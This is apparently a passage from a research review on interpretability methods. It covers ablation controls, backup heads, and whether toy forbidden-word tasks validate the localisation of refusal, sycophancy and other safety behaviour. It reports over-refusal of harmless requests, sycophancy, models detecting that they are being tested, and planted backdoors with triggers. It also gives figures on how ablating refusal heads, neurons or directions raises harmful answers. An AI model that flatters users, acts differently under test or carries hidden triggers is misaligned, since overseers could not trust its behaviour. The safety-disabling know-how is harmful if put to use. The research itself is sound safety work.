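Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the main heads, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

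The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until it is needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are already active. They studied true-or-false judgements in four chat models and varied the signal from the most important neurons gradually instead of deleting it. For 68 of 81 downstream units, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

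contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the signal is gone. A negative γ means the unit pushes against the signal and stops pushing as the signal fades. γ was negative for 52 of the 68 units, and Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights. They had selected units that write words related to truth, so the proportion may differ among other units.

The Llama-2 components that made a forbidden word more likely could be counterweights of this kind. In an invented example, a suppressor lowers the log-odds of "California" by 6 and a counterweight raises them by 2. If removing the suppressor reduces the counterweight's effect to 0.5, the log-odds rise by 4.5 instead of 6. The ablation would understate the suppressor's contribution even though no reserve component had become active.

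Removing a circuit can also leave much of a model's performance on a task intact if the circuit was incomplete. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether removing a published circuit makes the remaining model's performance independent of the original's. Both hard-coded circuits passed, but only one of the four from trained transformers did.

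### When general damage looks like a specific effect

Ablation can also make an unimportant component look important. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two effects of replacing a component's output. The model loses information, and the replacement value may also give later layers misleading information. To reduce the second effect, they search for the constant value that does the least damage. For the median component on the indirect-object task, the loss from this constant was only 11.1% of the loss from zeroing and 33.0% of the loss from using the average, so most of the apparent importance under those two methods came from the replacement value.

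This kind of damage is easy to misread when the task is to avoid a forbidden word. A model that can no longer process its instructions properly may say "California", which looks as if the researcher had removed the part that suppresses the word. A more severely damaged model may produce nonsense that never contains "California", which looks as if the ban still works.

Li and Janson's method involves tuning, but it is cautious because it tunes to preserve the behaviour. A researcher could train one constant per head to keep bans working across hundreds of different forbidden words. One constant can't encode which word each prompt forbids, so if the bans still fail, the head was probably supplying information that they need. Training the constant to make the model say "California" would bring back the problem that Wang and Veitch found.

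### A protocol for a forbidden string

To test a set of components, a researcher can measure both removal and restoration. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use a similar pair of scores for the components that make verbs agree with their subjects. Let L_C be the log-odds of "California" when the prompt forbids "California", and L_F the log-odds when it forbids "Florida". The scores are then

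removal = (L_C after ablating the set − L_C) / (L_F − L_C)

restoration = (L_F − L_F after patching the set) / (L_F − L_C)

To test removal, the researcher replaces the set's activations with their averages over prompts that forbid other words. To test restoration, the researcher runs the "Florida" prompt with the set's activations from the "California" prompt and checks whether the suppression reappears. A score of 1 means the set accounts for the whole difference.

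In the earlier invented example, L_C was −3.89 and L_F was 2.20. Suppose ablation raises L_C to −0.85 and patching lowers L_F to −2.67. Removal is then 3.04/6.09 ≈ 0.50 and restoration is 4.87/6.09 ≈ 0.80. The set can produce most of the suppression, but half of the suppression remains after ablation, so other components probably contribute or compensate.

These scores need controls, because a high removal score could still come from general damage.

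| Test | Result that supports the location | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate random sets of equal size from the same layers | The word rarely returns | Many ablations weaken the ban, so the selected set is not special |
| Ablate the selected set under an unrelated prohibition, such as "use no commas" | The model still avoids commas | The set helps the model follow instructions or prohibitions in general |
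| Ablate the selected set on ordinary text and on the question without a ban | Predictions and answers hardly change | General damage may explain the result |
| Repeat the removal test with words and wordings not used to select the set | Those bans fail too | The set is specific to "California" or to one phrasing |
| Patch the selected set into the "Florida" prompt | The suppression reappears | The set needs other components, or isn't part of the mechanism |

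If a selected set is no different from 99 random sets, it has a 1 in 100 chance of outscoring them all. But matching sets only by size is fairly weak, because most random heads may do very little. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. The 16 best matches did not reveal the backups.

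If the researcher tunes anything for the selected set, such as the strength of an edit, they need to tune it the same way for every random set. The comparison is still unfair if the type of edit suits the selected set better, as the standard edit suited the 16 truthfulness heads.

The unrelated prohibition has to be one that the intact model obeys reliably. If the ablation also makes the model break a ban on commas, the set may still help it obey the ban on "California", perhaps as an early stage that processes prohibitions of every kind. The researcher would then have located something broader than the suppression of a word. DEL makes a similar comparison when it checks whether removing one memorised text damages others.

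The scores are more informative together than individually. High restoration with low removal suggests that other components are compensating, and the researcher can look for those whose effects have grown, as Gong and colleagues do. High removal with low restoration is consistent with a necessary early step that can't produce the suppression alone, but also with general damage, which the tests on the unrelated prohibition and ordinary text should help to detect. If both scores are low, the method may have selected the wrong place or only a small part of a widely distributed mechanism.

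Even if a set of components passes every test, the result applies only to the version of the model tested. Yao and colleagues found that verb agreement in a 1-billion-parameter model depended on two heads early in training and on a different head later, while the model's accuracy stayed high. A developer who fine-tunes a model would have to repeat the tests.

Good controls may also show that a mechanism has no compact location. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that, in a task based on a small mathematical group, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect under study. Matched controls preserved the effect, and restoring the connection brought it back. The paper also reports a repeat on separate data. In a similar task with another group, however, cutting any single component removed at most 24% of the effect, and cutting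 a fixed route of four connections removed 68.7%.

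## Do results on toy tasks carry over to refusal and other safety behaviour?

Even if a method finds the components that stop a model saying "California", and the result survives every control, the method may not work on refusal. Refusal differs from a forbidden word in several ways, each of which could make the method fail or lead it to the wrong components.

### How refusal differs from a forbidden word

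A forbidden word is a fixed target, but harmful requests are an open category, ranging from fraud to dangerous medical advice, and no single token stands for all of them. A localisation method therefore has to average over many kinds of request and may return only what they share. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, searched for the MLP outputs behind refusal in five categories of request. When they kept the top 20% for each category in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average Jaccard index between two categories was 0.57, compared with about 0.11 expected for random selections of that size. They concluded that the categories largely share one mechanism. However, they used the same set of refusals and compliant openings for every category, so some of the overlap may come from those texts.

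A researcher can change the ban on "California" because it is in the prompt, but the rule against helping with a crime is in the weights and applies under every prompt. The researcher can therefore vary only the request, or compare the model with a version from before its safety training. That earlier version can also refuse harmful requests. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training, refused between 16% and 48% of them. Models trained to hide a secret word are more like models trained to refuse, in that their rule is also in the weights.

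A model can obey a ban on "California" by saying anything else, but a refusal requires a particular kind of reply. A head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to could therefore help with the ban and contribute nothing to a refusal. A refusal also runs over many tokens, so a score taken at one position can mislead. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) compares two refusal circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with 10,699 connections. At the end of the prompt, the circuits' faithfulness was 86% and 71%. When the model wrote whole replies with only one circuit intact, it refused 91% of harmful requests with the more faithful circuit and 52% with the other, so the single-position score understated the difference.

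Code can check whether a toy-task answer is "California", but a judge has to decide whether a reply refuses or helps, and can misclassify replies from a damaged model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ablated more and more heads in an early Qwen chat model. The share of vague replies, often beginning with an apology for not understanding, rose from 0% with 50 heads ablated to 46% with 200. A judge that looks only for harmful content would count those replies as safe, although the model was losing its ability to answer.

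Research cited by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu suggests that recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. A model might recognise a harmful request and still answer it, or refuse a harmless one. If an ablation makes the model answer harmful requests, the researcher can't tell from that alone which step it disrupted. This matters for monitoring, because a monitor for harmful requests needs the recognition step and should work even when the model fails to refuse.

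Finally, a model may classify a prompt as a likely test, and the outputs of some recent models mention this. Requests from a safety benchmark may look more like a test than the harmless prompts they are compared with. Patching between the two could then select components that detect the test, and these might not affect the response when a real user makes the same request. Most localisation studies use much smaller models, which may not react to tests in this way, but researchers can't assume the same of stronger models.

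### Matched pairs for refusal

The simplest comparison takes the difference between the average activations on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. Anything else that differs between the sets, such as topic or length, also affects the result.

Changing only one noun between paired prompts gives a much stricter comparison. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to study over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". The prompts in each pair had the same syntax, but one had a harmless object and the other a harmful one. The team scored each head by how much more it attended to the harmless noun than to the harmful one. They then weakened the highest-scoring heads and, in a second step, mixed in the predictions of an unmodified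 model given a safety prompt.

Even these pairs have a confound, because "process" is a technical word as well as a harmless object, so a head that attends to computing terms could score highly. The team's comparisons suggest that the noun wasn't essential. In one test, Llama-3-8B answered 96% of the harmless prompts when the team chose heads by attention to the noun, and 95% when they used words such as adjectives and prepositions instead. It handled 84% and 85% of the harmful prompts safely. The lowest-scoring heads did clearly worse (71% and 49%), so the choice of heads mattered, but the contrast between nouns had little advantage over a contrast between other words. Without the second step, the 96% fell to 70%.

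A looser method pairs a harmless prompt with a harmful variant on the same topic and in the same style. For example, a question about how banks detect forged cheques could be paired with a request to forge one. This suits categories in which no single noun distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it changes more of the wording. It also can't separate recognising harm from refusing, because the harmfulness of the prompt and the model's refusal change together.

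Kasliwal and colleagues had pairs of this kind, but for attribution they kept the harmful request fixed and changed the opening of the reply from a refusal to an agreement. Components that only detect the harm should then drop out of the results, because the request is the same in both runs. But the text already contains a refusal or an agreement when the measurement is made, so the method may find the components that continue a refusal and miss those that determine whether the model refuses.

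| Pair | What changes | What the pair can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Collections of harmful and harmless prompts | Topic, wording and outcome | Harm from anything else that differs between the collections |
| Same sentence, different object | One noun | The noun's harmfulness from its topic and frequency |
| Same topic, one harmful variant | The purpose and some wording | Recognising harm from refusing |
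| Same harmful request, different opening to the reply | The first words of the reply | Deciding to refuse from continuing a refusal |
| Same question, opposite instructions | An instruction | The model's own tendency from obedience to an instruction |

A fuller design would use four groups: harmful requests that the model refuses, harmful requests that it answers, harmless requests that it refuses, and harmless requests that it answers. A component that recognises harm should respond to harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them, while a component that carries out refusals should respond whenever the model refuses, even if the request is harmless. This design resembles the four prompts that separate forbidding "California" from mentioning it, except that researchers can choose whether a prompt forbids a word but not which requests the model refuses. The harmful requests that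 it answers may be vaguer or milder than those it refuses, so the groups would also need to be matched for vagueness and severity.

### Where researchers have located refusal

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from the residual stream sharply reduced refusals, and adding it caused them. Later researchers dispute that one direction is enough. Even if it is, many heads and MLPs can write along that direction or read from it, so it does not correspond to a single component.

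To find the connections that build the direction, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran each harmful prompt normally and with the direction erased, then looked for connections that would restore it. A circuit of 699 out of 260,956 connections (0.27%) recovered 99% of the direction. In a separate test, ablating the 3,000 highest-scoring connections lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating three matched random sets left them at about 4.6. Restoring only the direction then brought the log-odds back to 4.1.

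The random sets make this one of the better-controlled results on refusal. But the search looked only for connections that produce the direction, so it would have missed any route to refusal that doesn't use the direction. Such a route may exist, because after the researchers erased the direction, the model still refused 6% of harmful requests in one experiment and 31% in another. The researchers do not claim that natural refusal has only one dimension.

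For each harmful prompt, Huang and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much they wrote along the same direction, then ablated the top ones. Ablating even a moderate number greatly increased harmful answers, and the team concluded that safety depends on a small subset of heads. Most of these heads were in the middle and later layers, whereas an earlier method had found safety heads mainly in the early layers. As with forbidden words, the difference may come from the measurements, since Huang and colleagues' ranking counts only what a head writes directly.

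In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues looked for MLP neurons instead. They trained masks on the three base models to select neurons that could produce refusals with all other MLP neurons switched off, and without which the model would answer harmful requests. The masks selected less than 1% of the neurons. Ablating these almost eliminated refusals and raised the rate of harmful answers from 33–48% to about 90%. Ablating the same proportion of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

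The selected neurons also produced refusals to every harmful request in a separate dataset. This is limited evidence that the method localised refusal, because the masks covered only MLP neurons and every attention head stayed on. The training objective also gave no reward for answering harmless requests, so a circuit that refused everything would have passed.

Repeating the search gave different circuits. At one stage of safety training, circuits from independent searches had an average Jaccard index of 0.26, so two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their neurons, compared with less than 1% by chance. Despite this overlap, none of them can be the only refusal circuit. This resembles the experiment in which optimised edits worked at many random heads. Comparing a circuit with random neurons controls for its size, but not for the optimiser having chosen it specifically to make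 the model comply. A stricter test would be to rerun the optimiser on a random half of the neurons and see whether it still succeeds.

Training can also change how widely safety is spread across attention heads. Huang's team fine-tuned four chat models, switching off each head with a probability of one half whenever the training example was a harmful request. When the team ablated heads after this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly than before. Under one jailbreak method, the rate of harmful answers fell from 71% to 0% in Llama-2 and from 100% to 21% in Qwen2, with little change in over-refusal.

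The team concluded that safety had spread over more heads, which is plausible. But they compared the new models with the originals, so some of the improvement may come from the extra safety training rather than from switching off heads. Some of the mechanism could also have moved into the MLP layers, where ablating heads would not find it. Either way, a behaviour with a compact location in one version of a model may not have one in the next.

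### Sycophancy and bad medical advice

Other safety behaviours may be organised differently from refusal, even in the same model. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They used the same questions with instructions to be sycophantic and with instructions not to be, then calculated a direction from the difference.

Steering the model along this direction lowered its sycophancy score from 80 to 39. A circuit of 2,998 connections carried almost the entire effect, while a random circuit carried none. However, a successful intervention is not enough to show where in the model a behaviour is located.

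The researchers then replaced only this direction in the sycophantic run with its value from the matched run, which removed 30% of the preference shift caused by the instructions. Replacing everything except the direction removed 49%, and replacing the complete state removed 81%. The small circuit explains how the researchers' intervention affects the output, but the model's response to the instructions depends on much more than that circuit.

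They also searched for a circuit directly from the instructions to the answers. Ablating 9,776 connections lowered the sycophancy score from 82 to 20, but keeping only those connections gave a score of 27. Preserving most of the behaviour took about 100,000 connections. The researchers had no random circuits of equal size for this test, so some of the effect of ablation may have been general damage.

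An exploratory comparison from August 2026 also favours a distributed repair over a single direction. One researcher took a Qwen model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and tried several ways to correct it. The most successful method replaced the fine-tuned model's activations in 17 attention heads with the original model's activations on the same prompt. An automatic judge rated 36 answers from each version without being told which version had produced them.

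| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Activations of 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Single direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The comparison is uneven because the copied activations bring new information from the good model for every question, while the direction stays the same. The heads may therefore have delivered much of the safe answer. The search selected only heads, although fine-tuning had changed MLP weights. Repairing the model at these heads works, but training may have introduced the fault elsewhere.

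On multiple-choice questions, the chosen heads moved the model towards safe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. But the chosen heads also raised an unrelated science score by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random components, so their effect was not entirely specific to medical questions.

The researcher also tried to create the fault by adding the direction to the original model. The model's preference for safe multiple-choice answers fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2. By that measure the change succeeded completely, but 9 of the model's 15 written answers remained safe, compared with 14 before the change and 12 after adding a random direction. A researcher who had only used a forbidden-word task scored at one token would not have seen this gap between the model's preferences and its written answers.

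In a separate experiment on sycophancy, ablating 12 components reduced sycophantic choices only from 97% to 78%, which fits the broad mechanism that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found. The search first favoured three heads whose ablation passed a check on science questions but sharply reduced another trait, agreeableness. A test of general ability can therefore miss damage to a related behaviour.

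### One method on a harmless behaviour and on safety

The most direct evidence comes from applying one method to both toy tasks and safety behaviour. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) represented a concept as a vector, selected the attention heads whose outputs pointed closest to that vector's direction, and then weakened or amplified those heads.

Five heads in Gemma 2 2B were selected for each harmless concept. Weakening the "French" heads reduced the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 85% to 2%. With the "dog" heads weakened, the model named the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. For safety, ten heads were selected in each of three chat models, and weakening them raised the rate of harmful answers from 0–8% to 71–84%.

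By these measures, the method succeeded on both kinds of concept, but amplifying the heads raised a doubt about the safety result. When Su and colleagues amplified the "San Francisco" heads, the model repeated the city's name. When they amplified the "safety" heads on a harmful request, it repeated the word "safety" instead of writing a refusal. Promoting the words "San Francisco" is close to what heads for that concept should do. But refusal is a decision about how to respond, and heads that promote the word "safety" may represent the topic without determining whether the model refuses.

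Su and colleagues took the repetition as evidence that they had isolated the right heads and that the model falsely associates the abstract idea with the word. But strong amplification can make the output of a few heads dominate the residual stream, so the repetition may reveal little about what those heads normally do.

The procedure also changed between the two uses. The team took the vectors for harmless concepts from a sparse autoencoder, but computed the safety vector from harmful and harmless prompts. For safety, they searched for the most effective intervention strength in each model. Success with "dog" therefore doesn't validate the whole procedure for safety. The main text also reports no test on random heads.

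*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct comparison by using learned masks to find both planted backdoors and the effects of ordinary safety training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that fine-tuning links to a trigger. One of the planted backdoors made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give a fixed refusal when a harmless prompt began with a nonsense phrase. This backdoor has most of the qualities of a toy task because the behaviour is harmless, controlled and easy to check.

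The team removed the selected neurons, whole heads or a mixture of the two, and measured what remained. The table also shows the percentage-point change on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Units | Planted refusals left (from 100%) | Change on MMLU | Harmful answers after removing safety parts (from 0.8%) | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.0% | −1.6 | 96.1% | −5.5 |
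| Heads | 6.6% | −0.7 | 60.2% | −10.4 |
| Heads and neurons | 0.8% | −1.3 | 96.9% | −5.5 |

Success on the backdoor carried over to safety when the search was over neurons, but only partly when it was over whole attention heads. Removing 3.6% of the heads nearly eliminated the backdoor with almost no side effects. For safety, the search removed 8.9% of the heads, but about 40% of harmful requests still produced no harmful answer, and the model lost over ten points on MMLU. Testing the head-level search only on the backdoor would therefore have overstated how well it works on safety.

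The backdoor had no known location, so this comparison shows how well the method removes a behaviour, not whether it finds the right place. The planted behaviour may also have been unusually easy to find because it came from narrow fine-tuning. In addition, the study uses "safety circuit" for two different selections: the parts whose removal disabled safety (3.0% of the heads and 0.8% of the neurons) and the parts that could refuse on their own (0.3% of the heads and 1.4% of the neurons).

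### Which controls the studies ran

| Study | Parts selected | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Ten heads | Other ways of bypassing refusal; no random heads in the main text |
| Huang and colleagues | A small share of heads | The same models after further training; no random heads in the main text |
| Yu and colleagues, *SafeSeek* | About 3% of heads and 0.8% of neurons | Tests of general ability; no random sets in the main text |
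| Yu and colleagues, *SafeEvo* | Under 1% of MLP neurons | Random neurons at the same density; repeated searches |
| Wang and colleagues, over-refusal | A fixed number of heads | Lowest-scoring heads; heads chosen by other words |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | 15% or 20% of MLP outputs | Lowest-ranked outputs; all MLP outputs |
| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | Small sets of connections | Matched random sets, for most tests |

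Tests of general ability can't show that other sets of components would have failed. Comparisons with other sets can give different results in different models. Kasliwal and colleagues strengthened refusal by training only the selected MLP outputs, then repeated the experiment with the lowest-ranked ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the refusal rate for harmful requests, averaged over the five categories, was about 20 percentage points higher with the selected outputs than with the lowest-ranked ones. In Gemma 3 4B, it was only about 4 points higher. They chose the strength of the edit for the selected outputs and reused it for the others, so both gaps may be too large.

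*SafeEvo* found a clearer advantage in a similar comparison repeated with four training seeds. It limited safety training in Llama-3-8B to either its refusal circuit or an equal number of random parameters. Harmful answers fell from about 50% to 5% with the circuit and to 20% with the random parameters. Training the circuit worked better, but training random parameters still produced about two-thirds as much improvement. Without the random comparison, a researcher could easily have credited the circuit's location with the whole effect.

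### How much a pass or a failure should count

Toy tasks are good at exposing faulty methods because they rule out many other explanations for a failure. If a method can't find components that suppress "California" when the prompts are matched and code can check the outcome, there is little reason to trust it on harmful requests, where a fallible judge assesses the outcome. A toy task can also reveal mistakes in software or scoring before anyone applies the method to a behaviour where nobody knows the answer.

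A pass is weaker evidence, because a method could pass by exploiting something that refusal lacks, such as a named word for heads to attend to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all candidate methods can find the components behind refusal. Of these, 95% would pass a forbidden-word test, but so would 60% of the others. The chance that a method works on refusal is then

after a pass: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

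after a failure: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 0.11

Passing the toy task raises the chance that a method is sound from 50% to 61%, while failing lowers it to 11%. These figures depend on the assumptions, and a failure counts this heavily only if sound methods rarely fail the task. Specialised methods may be an exception. For example, a method that examines only MLP neurons could miss the attention heads that enforce a ban in the prompt, but still be useful for a behaviour that training stored in MLP weights.

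Researchers could learn more from a pass by changing features of the toy task. For example, they could fine-tune a model to decline questions about birds. This would put the rule in the weights, extend it to an open category and require whole replies, while keeping the content harmless. If a method that worked on "California" failed on birds, the researchers could test each change separately to find out which one caused the failure.
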